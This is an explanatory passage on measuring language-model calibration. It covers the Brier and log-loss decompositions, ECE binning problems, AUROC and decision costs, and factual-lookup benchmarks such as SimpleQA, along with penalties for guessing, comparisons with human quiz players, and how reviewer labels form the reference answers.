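$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

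In this formula nₖ answers share the confidence pₖ, aₖ is their accuracy, and ā is the accuracy over the whole test.

- **Reliability** is the squared calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0050.
- **Resolution** measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, so higher is better. Here it is 0.4 × 0.17² + 0.4 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.0206.
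- **Uncertainty** depends only on the share of right answers. Here it is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971.

Together they give 0.0050 − 0.0206 + 0.1971 = 0.1815. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence, but grouping answers with slightly different confidence levels leaves a small remainder.

Poor calibration therefore accounts for only 0.005 of the model's Brier score. The largest term is uncertainty, which depends on accuracy and would be 0.09 for a model that got 90% of its answers right, so comparing two models' Brier scores partly compares their accuracy. If the example model stated 0.73 for every answer, its Brier score would equal its uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses that score as a benchmark and counts a forecast as useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The example model meets this condition,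 with a resolution of 0.0206 and a reliability term of 0.0050.

A classifier can have high resolution and still be wrong, because resolution ignores whether predictions point toward or away from the correct answer. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes an extreme case, a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. This classifier has the highest possible resolution, and only its reliability term, which equals 1, reflects its errors.

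Brier scores from different papers may also be on different scales. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, add up the squared gaps for all the options, which gives a maximum of 2 rather than 1.

### Log loss, and why honest probabilities score best

Log loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\mathrm{LL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

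With log loss, a right answer given at 0.95 confidence scores 0.05 and a wrong one scores 3.00. A wrong answer scores 4.61 at 0.99 confidence and infinity at 1, whereas the Brier score above cannot exceed 1 for any answer. Sharma and colleagues avoid infinite values by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which caps the loss for one answer at 9.2. The log loss for the 100 answers is 0.545.

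The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states q. Its expected Brier score is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected Brier score is lowest when the model states a confidence of 0.7. Stating 0.9 or 0.5 raises it by 0.04. Expected log loss is also lowest at 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 0.76 at 0.9. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including log loss, can be split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

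The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. An uninformative model that states a confidence of 0.73 for each of the 100 answers has an ECE of 0, better than the original model's 0.06. The Brier score and log loss, which are both proper, rate the original model as better. Its Brier score is 0.1815 against the uninformative model's 0.197, and its log loss is 0.545 against 0.583. A model can get an ECE close to zero without seeing the test results by stating its accuracy on similar questions as its confidence in every answer.

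Small tests add to the problem because they tend to give a lower ECE to a model that always states the same confidence. If the original model corrected its confidence to the true rates of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.55, its ECE would still average about 0.056 on a test of 100 answers. A model that correctly stated 0.73 every time would average about 0.035, because all its answers would be in one large bin.

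Several recent papers on language models, including *CALIBER* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), give this weakness as a reason not to report the ECE alone. It matters in practice because many chat-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) found. If such a model's accuracy happens to be close to its nearly constant confidence, its ECE looks good. The paper therefore includes calibration plots along with the ECE.

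### Calibration slope and fitted temperature

Two further measures show the direction of the error. Both use log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%. For the calibration slope, the tester fits this line to the results:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{right}) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(p)$$

A calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. When the intercept is near 0, a slope below 1 means that the model's confidence figures are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0, answers given at 95% confidence are right only 81% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which applies the method to prediction-market prices, warns that the slope is harder to interpret when the intercept is large.

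The 100 answers give a slope of about 0.75 and an intercept of −0.09. This slope suggests overconfidence, but its standard error is 0.24, so a true slope of 1 is quite possible. The tester can also fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which shows whether confidence is too high or too low overall. For the 100 answers, this intercept is −0.39, and a negative value means that confidence is too high. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses this method for medical risks.

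The tester can also fit a temperature, T, by dividing the log-odds by T and choosing the value that gives the lowest log loss. If a model gives probabilities for several options, the tester divides the scores behind all of them by T. A T above 1 means the model was overconfident, because its figures had to move towards 50% to fit the results, and a T below 1 means it was underconfident. For plain right-or-wrong confidence, T is the inverse of the slope with the intercept held at 0.

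In the example, T is about 1.4. By a likelihood-ratio test, a calibrated model would give a T at least this far from 1 about 7% of the time. This is stronger evidence of miscalibration than the ECE gives, because the temperature reflects the direction of the gaps, and neither gap shows underconfidence. It still doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

A fitted temperature shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not. Sharma and colleagues asked models to assign support tickets a priority from 0 to 4 under a stated rule. TypeSafe's Jev had a fitted temperature of 0.66, so it was underconfident. Google's Gemma 4 31B, restricted to the option letters, had one of 5.13, so it was severely overconfident. Their ECEs were 2.2 and 25.4 times the noise floor, which shows only that Gemma's error was larger. A fitted temperature is meaningless if a model gets every answer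 in the fitting data right, because the best fit then pushes all confidence to 100%.

### What the bins change

The ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. In the variant where 34 of the 40 answers at 0.75 were right, the ECE is 0.06 with a separate bin for each confidence level. With all the answers in one wide bin, there are 81 right answers against an expected 79, and the ECE drops to 0.02. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel, but narrow bins hold fewer answers, which makes the accuracy measured in each bin noisier.

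Khan and Misri calculated Laya's ECE separately for four groups of questions and averaged the results. The average rose from 0.133 with 5 bins of equal width to 0.143 with 10, 0.149 with 15 and 0.156 with 20. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.141. These differences are modest, but as large as some that papers report between models.

A more basic problem is that a tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in the ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at exactly 0.50 confidence and gets 50 right, for an ECE of 0. If its confidence drops to 0.499 on the right answers and rises to 0.501 on the wrong ones, a bin boundary at 0.50 puts the two groups in separate bins. One bin then has an accuracy of 100% and the other 0%, and the ECE rises to about 0.50.

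Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth calibration error avoids this by replacing the bins with a sliding average. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between result and confidence for nearby answers, with the nearest weighted most. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, weighted by how many answers lie nearby. In the case above, the differences for the right answers at 0.499 and the wrong ones at 0.501 cancel, so the error stays close to 0. On one data set, Błasiok and Nakkiran got 0.138 with this method and 0.161 with 15 bins. For the original 100 answers, the smooth error is 0.06 at any width of averaging, because there are no opposite differences to cancel.

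The smoothing width still matters in general. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets it automatically, while *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with binned ones. The problem with binning may be smaller in practice than the theory suggests. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with its own smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. With smoothing, the constant figure of 0.73 still gets a perfect score.

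Berta and colleagues instead estimate calibration error by fitting a correction to the model's confidence on part of the data and measuring how much it improves the score on the rest. The true calibration error equals the improvement from the best possible correction. A fitted correction can at most match that improvement on average, so the estimate is too low on average, while binned ECE tends to be too high. They also prove that no unbiased estimate exists even in the simplest setting. Reporting both figures would give a rough range for the true error.

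### Error ranking

Error ranking requires a separate measure, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The 100-answer example has 73 right and 27 wrong answers, which make 1,971 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,062 of them, and 607 are ties:

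$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1062 + 0.5 \times 607}{1971} \approx 0.69$$

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as someone accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. Accepting only the 40 answers at 0.95 confidence gives an error rate of 10%. Adding the next 40 raises it to 22.5%, and accepting all 100 raises it to 27%. The area under this curve (AURC) is about 0.16 here, and lower is better. An uninformative ranking would give 0.27, the model's overall error rate. AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and a low value may just mean that a model makes few mistakes.

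The measures can disagree sharply, as they do for two extreme models that get the same 73 answers right as the original. One always gives a confidence of 0.73, and the other gives 0.98 for every right answer and 0.88 for every wrong one.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Errors in the 40 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.69 | 10% |
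| Always 0.73 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.583 | 0.50 | 27% on average |
| 0.98 if right, 0.88 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.209 | 0.587 | 1.00 | 0% |

The third model has the worst calibration, Brier score and log loss, but rejecting its answers with confidence below 0.9 would remove every mistake. Recalibration could also fix its confidence figures, whereas no adjustment could make the constant 0.73 informative.

Real models show milder versions of this contrast. Like Jev, Laya outputs a separate "confidence" field as well as the probability of its top answer. On 1,040 questions, Khan and Misri found that the top answer's probability had an ECE of 0.072, while the confidence field had an ECE of 0.307. Their AURCs were almost the same, at 0.187 and 0.197, so either would do for deciding which answers to check first.

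Changes to a model can also improve its calibration while making its confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had tuned further on human preferences. Calibration error, calculated with squared gaps, was 0.365 for the original and 0.325 for the tuned version, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, about chance level. The comparison covers only one pair of models and 200 questions, so it doesn't show that such tuning usually has this effect.

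Adjusting a model's confidence figures afterwards does little to help rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placements by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 296 were correct. Scaling with a temperature of 16.5 lowered the model's average confidence from 97% to 53%. The ECE fell from 0.442 to 0.157, but the AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Brier score improved from 0.439 to 0.271, but using the model's overall accuracy of 53.4% as the confidence for every placement would have scored a better 0.249.

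### Measuring the cost of decisions

*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) argues that neither binned nor smooth expected calibration error (ECE) measures how informative a model's confidence scores are, and instead proposes measuring how useful they are for making decisions.

Sharma and colleagues' test of phishing detection shows why ranking and accuracy are not enough for this purpose. Jev classified about 98% of the 500 emails correctly and ranked its few errors almost perfectly, but it was underconfident, with a fitted temperature of 0.21. The researchers then assumed that a missed attack is as bad as 20 false alarms, which makes it best to flag any email with more than a 4.8% (1 in 21) chance of being phishing. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above that threshold, so following its probabilities meant flagging 498 of the 500 emails.

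The ECE would not have predicted which models' probabilities would improve decisions. On ticket priority, Sharma and colleagues penalised under-prioritising a ticket twice as heavily as over-prioritising it. They compared two ways of deciding: using the model's top answer, and using its probabilities to choose the level with the lowest expected penalty. For Jev, using the probabilities raised the total penalty per 10,000 decisions from 1,080 to 2,300. For Kev-4B, a small open decision model, it lowered the penalty from 8,980 to 5,000, even though Kev's ECE was 2.8 times its noise floor, compared with 2.2 times for Jev. Jev's top answers were usually right, so acting on its underconfident probabilities mostly turned correct decisions into wrong ones. Kev's top answers were poor enough that even badly calibrated probabilities improved on them.

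## Calibration on factual lookup

Calibration is simplest to test on factual lookups, because a record can confirm the answer and a model's uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing the fact. But a grader still has to match the model's free-text answer to the reference answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer with high confidence every time.

### How a question gets one stable answer

The Motavita question comes from SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues required the trainers who wrote its questions to make sure each had only one right answer. Trainers could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company", just as the Motavita question asks for a year. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to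 name the season.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar test that also requires Wikipedia to support every answer. Such facts were probably in the models' training data, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to retain or recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data. SimpleQA does not require Wikipedia support, although Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions.

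A second trainer answered each SimpleQA question independently and said whether it had a single answer that would not change. The two trainers' sources had to come from at least two different websites. Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases and the third trainer in 13. The remaining 28 questions had real faults, which gave the error estimate of 3%. This check would miss a faulty question if all three trainers had relied on the same wrong date.

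### Right, wrong or not attempted

A language model compares the tested model's answer to each question with the reference answer and marks it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the Motavita question, "It was founded in 1816" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. "I think it was 1780, but I'm not sure" is incorrect, because a wrong year is marked incorrect even when the answer is hedged. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers, 100 with each mark, and disagreed with the grader on two.

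They combine the marks into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Wei and colleagues point out that this score rewards guessing whenever a model has at least a 50% chance of being right. The threshold is usually much lower, because one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), which is roughly half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative in which each wrong answer costs a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 9 points, a model needs to get at least 90% of its attempted answers right to score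 above zero, and none of the eight models they tested in 2024 did.

### Plotting confidence against accuracy

To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues asked the models for a "best guess" and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 equal-width bins and plotted accuracy against stated confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence but stayed well below it, so the models were overconfident. OpenAI's o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini.

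Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and used the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence. By this measure, o1-preview was close to calibrated. However, they counted only identical strings as the same answer, which lowers the largest share and may have hidden some overconfidence.

The way trainers chose questions biases the results in the other direction. Each trainer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. Matta and colleagues described a similar selection, in which a test includes only the questions a model got wrong. The effect is weaker here because a model's answers vary and other models make different mistakes, but overconfidence on SimpleQA is a poor estimate of overconfidence on the questions people usually ask.

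### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in 2025. They dropped the Motavita question, one of 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and kept one about Tipacoque instead. Near-duplicates matter for calibration because the noise floor assumes that answers are independent. If a model is overconfident about Colombian founding dates, all 119 questions will show the same gap between confidence and accuracy, and the test will seem to provide more evidence than it does.

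Haas and colleagues also removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because their wording was ambiguous or their sources conflicted. That is far more than the 3% Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues used a stricter standard and had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong. Favouring those questions tends to select faulty ones, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. In a calibration test, a confident correct answer to such a question is counted as a confident error.

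Haas and colleagues made two changes to the marking as well:

- **Numbers now have an acceptable range.** One model said that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, so the old grader marked the model wrong. The new one accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.
- **An answer has to commit to one candidate.** If a model lists several possible answers and does not choose among them, the new grader marks the question as not attempted. The original instructions gave an answer of this kind as an example of an incorrect one.

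The second change affects calibration figures directly, because testers often leave unattempted questions out of the ECE.

SimpleQA Verified still selects questions by how models answered them. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and at the end they removed 73 more questions because leading models all got them right. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, while o4-mini's was 2.9 points higher, as we would expect if the selection disadvantaged the models used to make it. The set also tests only memory, and models that can search the web get nearly everything right.

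### Before and after chat tuning

Early evidence on factual calibration was more encouraging, but came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. They found no noticeable link across tasks between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

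Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". A model trained on trivia partly predicted which mathematics and programming questions it would answer correctly, though its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. The estimate rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. To test whether the model had only learned which questions are hard for all models, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, but it suggests that P(IK) partly reflects what a particular model has learned.

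In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer tunes a model by rewarding good answers. GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage and clearly less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of these results.

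They also explain why pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce calibration. The model learns to predict text by reducing its log loss. If it gave too much probability to some group of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss, so training should remove such simple errors. Reinforcement learning instead optimises a reward, which need not favour accurate probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so tuning on their ratings can reward confidence that the model's accuracy does not justify.

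The damage may be partly superficial, since Kadavath and colleagues restored fairly good calibration in their own tuned models by adjusting a single temperature. But both this result and GPT-4's are for questions with listed options. A model that gives sensible probabilities to four listed years may still write a wrong year with high confidence when it has to supply one itself.

### Rare facts and the reward for guessing

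Kalai and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods because pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge and the usual way of scoring benchmarks rewards guessing.

A model can learn spelling from patterns, because each word appears many times and similar words follow similar rules. Birthdays have no such pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

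They estimate how common such gaps are from the singleton rate, written sr, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If many of the items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. For facts with no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} + \delta \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

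Here K is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 if the questions are about birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities for texts fit the training data. If the singleton rate is 20% and N is 100 million, 2/K is about 0.005 and the last term is about 0.015. A pretrained model with δ near zero would then make errors at least 18% of the time.

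The theorem uses "calibration" differently from tests of confidence. A small δ means the model reproduces the training text well, including how often people state a birthday instead of saying they don't know it. A model that said "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday would have a large δ, yet its confidence could match its accuracy perfectly. So the theorem does not imply that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy has to state falsehoods.

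The singleton rate also doesn't fully account for the errors models make. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate should be low, but models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the way neural networks store information, which is less reliable than a database.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess, but most benchmarks don't reward this. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

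They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0, and the expected score of an answer becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for four levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
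|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and refuse when the penalty is 9. A tester can therefore check calibration without asking the model how confident it is, by seeing whether it answers and refuses at the right thresholds.

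The ranking of models on SimpleQA Verified can depend on whether wrong answers are penalised. OpenAI's o4-mini got 23.0% of the questions right and 73.5% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 17.3% right, 23.1% wrong and did not attempt the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −50.5 per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini would score −5.8.

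### Objections to the guessing argument

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that benchmarks are the main reason models guess. All the large developers face the same leaderboards, yet in Haas and colleagues' test Claude Opus 4 did not attempt 64.5% of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro skipped only 1.1%. Developers' own choices evidently matter a great deal. If raters prefer confident answers, models tuned on their ratings will keep guessing even after the benchmarks change.

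Kalai and colleagues raise several objections themselves. People seldom state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model might learn to follow stated penalties but still guess when none are stated. The three marks are crude, because a small slip scores the same as a complete invention and an accurate hedge such as "sometime in autumn" earns no credit. Search does not remove the problem, since a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing if wrong answers carry no penalty.

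### Recent models and errors that repeat

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first took a single answer to each question from each model. They then had each model write two independent answers and judge whether they were consistent. If they were, the first answer counted; otherwise, the model abstained. Readers can calculate the share of questions each model got right and wrong from the published scores, which are given with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

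| Model | Single answer: right | Single answer: wrong | With filter: right | With filter: wrong | Accuracy of answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | about 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | about 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | about 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | about 63% |

The filter removed many errors like the birthday one, where a model that doesn't know the answer gives a different one each time, but a large share of errors survived. If a tester treated agreement between two answers as 100% confidence, confidence would exceed accuracy by between 13 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 37 points (Claude Opus 4.5). More samples would catch some of the surviving errors, but not those a model makes every time. Some of the surviving errors are due to faulty reference answers, which affect an estimated 3% of questions.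 If all of those questions were among Gemini 3 Pro's surviving errors, they would account for a third of those errors.

In a further test, the researchers told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. When they gave single answers, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right with credit equivalent to a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with credit equivalent to a penalty of 9. All four models therefore had negative scores at both levels and would have scored better by refusing every question.

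These models date from 2025, and the figures don't show how their successors behave. They also don't include an ECE, because no model stated a probability. Tao and colleagues' ECE of 0.289 for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA is a closer guide for confidence written as a number, and it also indicates a large error.

A low ECE on factual questions can be misleading too. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of measuring confidence on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The paper's own method compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after a description of factual statements with the probability it assigns to the same statement after a description of non-factual ones. The method's ECE was 0.158 in English and 0.060 in Hindi, so the model seems much better calibrated in Hindi. But its AUROC was 0.78 in English and 0.58 in Hindi, so it ranked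 errors much less well in Hindi. The Hindi confidence estimates were mostly close to 50%, and their Brier score of 0.248 was barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Other measures of uncertainty don't reliably reveal factual errors either. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 of them on four tasks, including short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. Their ability to pick out bad answers varied widely and was often poor, and the best measures for one task or model were often not the best for another. The study used three small models from 2023, so newer ones may behave differently, but the results are a reason to check a measure on the model and questions it will be used for.

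### Comparing models with people

Calibration figures for models are easier to judge next to figures for people. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on 243 quiz questions, each made up of at least five sentences of clues that get steadily easier. Players can buzz in to answer at any point, so a well-calibrated team buzzes as soon as it is likely to be right, but not before. On a question whose answer was Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while the human team waited for more clues and won 10.

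Seventeen teams of experienced players and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B) played 93 matches. The models buzzed with wrong answers more often than the human teams and with right answers less often. Through most of each question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the right answer more often than three-quarters of the people did, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference. In a separate survey of 15 players, those who had the right answer were usually more than 50% likely to buzz. When the models had the right answer, their likelihood of buzzing stayed below 45%.

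Sung and colleagues also calculated the ECE of six models after each clue. When the models wrote their confidence as a number, ECE was 0.224 for GPT-4o, 0.259 for GPT-4 and 0.784 for Mistral 7B. When confidence came from token probabilities, ECE was 0.353, 0.388 and 0.677, so GPT-4o and GPT-4 were better calibrated with written numbers and Mistral 7B was worse.

They propose a new measure, CalScore, which gives extra weight to clues at which few people know the answer, because users are least able to spot a model's mistakes there. For one question q, it is

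$$\mathrm{CalScore}_q = 1 - r\bigl(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\bigr)$$

Here cₜ is the model's confidence after clue t, gₜ is 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and hₜ is the share of human buzzes that were correct and made by that point. The function r rescales the average to between 0 and 1, and a lower score is better. All six models did worse on CalScore than on the same measure without the human weighting.

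Despite its name, CalScore does not reward calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on clues that no human team has answered yet. If it states 60% confidence each time, the average inside the formula is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. If it states 100% confidence each time, the average rises to 0.20, which improves its CalScore. The buzzing results and the ECE are therefore better evidence about calibration.

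The buzzing results also have limits. People did not state probabilities, and their decisions about when to buzz were partly tactical. Sung and colleagues chose each model's buzzing threshold using older, easier questions, so some early buzzes may come from a badly placed threshold rather than from the model's confidence figures. The question writers had also revised their clues until GPT-3.5 failed on them, which made the questions unusually hard for models. Even so, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players in every subject, while GPT-4 had a worse one in every subject. People were better calibrated than most of the models tested, but these people were skilled players, and the finding may not hold for newer models.

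The kinds of question that caused trouble are probably more lasting. Models did best when a clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, such as the protein TRF2 in a question on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. They did worst when the clues described something without naming it, or when several answers seemed plausible. For example, the expected answer to a question about a Buddhist symbol was fish, but other animals have symbolic meanings in Buddhism too. Names could also mislead. A question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, who came from there, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston". Repeated sampling may well miss an error like this, because every sample is based on the same misleading clue.

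## How human review produces the reference answer

Reviewers' labels are the only source of the right answer in a language judgement task, unlike in a factual lookup. The project team writes instructions, chooses reviewers, has them label each item independently, and then either reduces their labels to one answer or keeps them all. Each of these choices can change the measured calibration of the same model.

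### Instructions and reviewers

The 100 new labels for the headphones item come from ChaosNLI, a data set for which Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. They told reviewers to choose the best category even when they felt uncertain. The labels therefore don't record whether a reviewer hesitated between "implied" and "neither", and their distribution shows only how reviewers differed from each other.

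Instructions also affect how much people disagree. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) compares three data sets about morals and values. The guidelines for tweets and Reddit posts encouraged reviewers to follow their own intuition, while the guidelines for written arguments were stricter. Features of the text, such as its complexity and emotional tone, explained 18% of the variation in disagreement for the tweets, 10% for the Reddit posts and 3% for the arguments. Falk and Lapesa suggest that the stricter guidelines are one reason for the 3% figure, but the arguments were also better written, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

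Projects usually check reviewers by whether they agree with each other. On disputed items this would penalise people for a reasonable minority reading, so Nie and colleagues tested reviewers only on items with a clear answer. To find these items, they collected 50 labels for each candidate and kept the candidates on which more than 95% of people agreed. Applicants had to label five such items correctly, and about 40% failed. Those who passed labelled 10 to 12 more as training. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and reviewers lost access if their accuracy fell below 75% or they got four checks wrong in a row. The training and hidden checks removed another 14%.

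This screening catches careless people without directly rewarding anyone for agreeing with others on hard items. It may still exclude some careful people who interpret a word like "definitely" unusually strictly, and the label distribution would then omit their readings.

### From several labels to one answer

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, which discards the size of the majority. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that an image that six of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one that all ten call positive. A vote can also produce a label that no majority supports. Reviewers split 50 to 50 on the parachute item, yet Nie and colleagues list its majority label as "implied". A model that answers "neither" with 50% confidence is marked wrong on that item, although half the reviewers would agree with it.

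Some projects go further and drop items with low agreement among reviewers, which Plank criticises as a waste of data. Dropping these items also weakens a calibration test, because it removes the ones on which a model ought to have low confidence.

Reviewers can instead discuss their differences until they agree. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two people scored 4,134 pieces of advice from language models on three scales. If their scores differed by two points or more on any scale, they compared written reasons and agreed on either one of the original scores or a third one. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students sorted paragraphs from court opinions by their style of reasoning and could flag a label as "low confidence". The team discussed and voted on each of the 101 flagged paragraphs, out of 2,748, and the final data contain only the team's label for these.

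Reviewers who discuss their disagreements can correct a misreading that a vote would count as an opinion. But the label they agree on no longer represents several independent judgments, and a confident or senior reviewer may have persuaded the others.

A project can also let one expert decide the reference answer. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), two law students marked up the arguments in 42 court cases, and a professor of tax law decided the final version. Both students independently marked up only ten of the cases, so there is no measure of how much two trained readers would have differed on the other 32. It is also unknown whether a second professor would have made the same final decisions.

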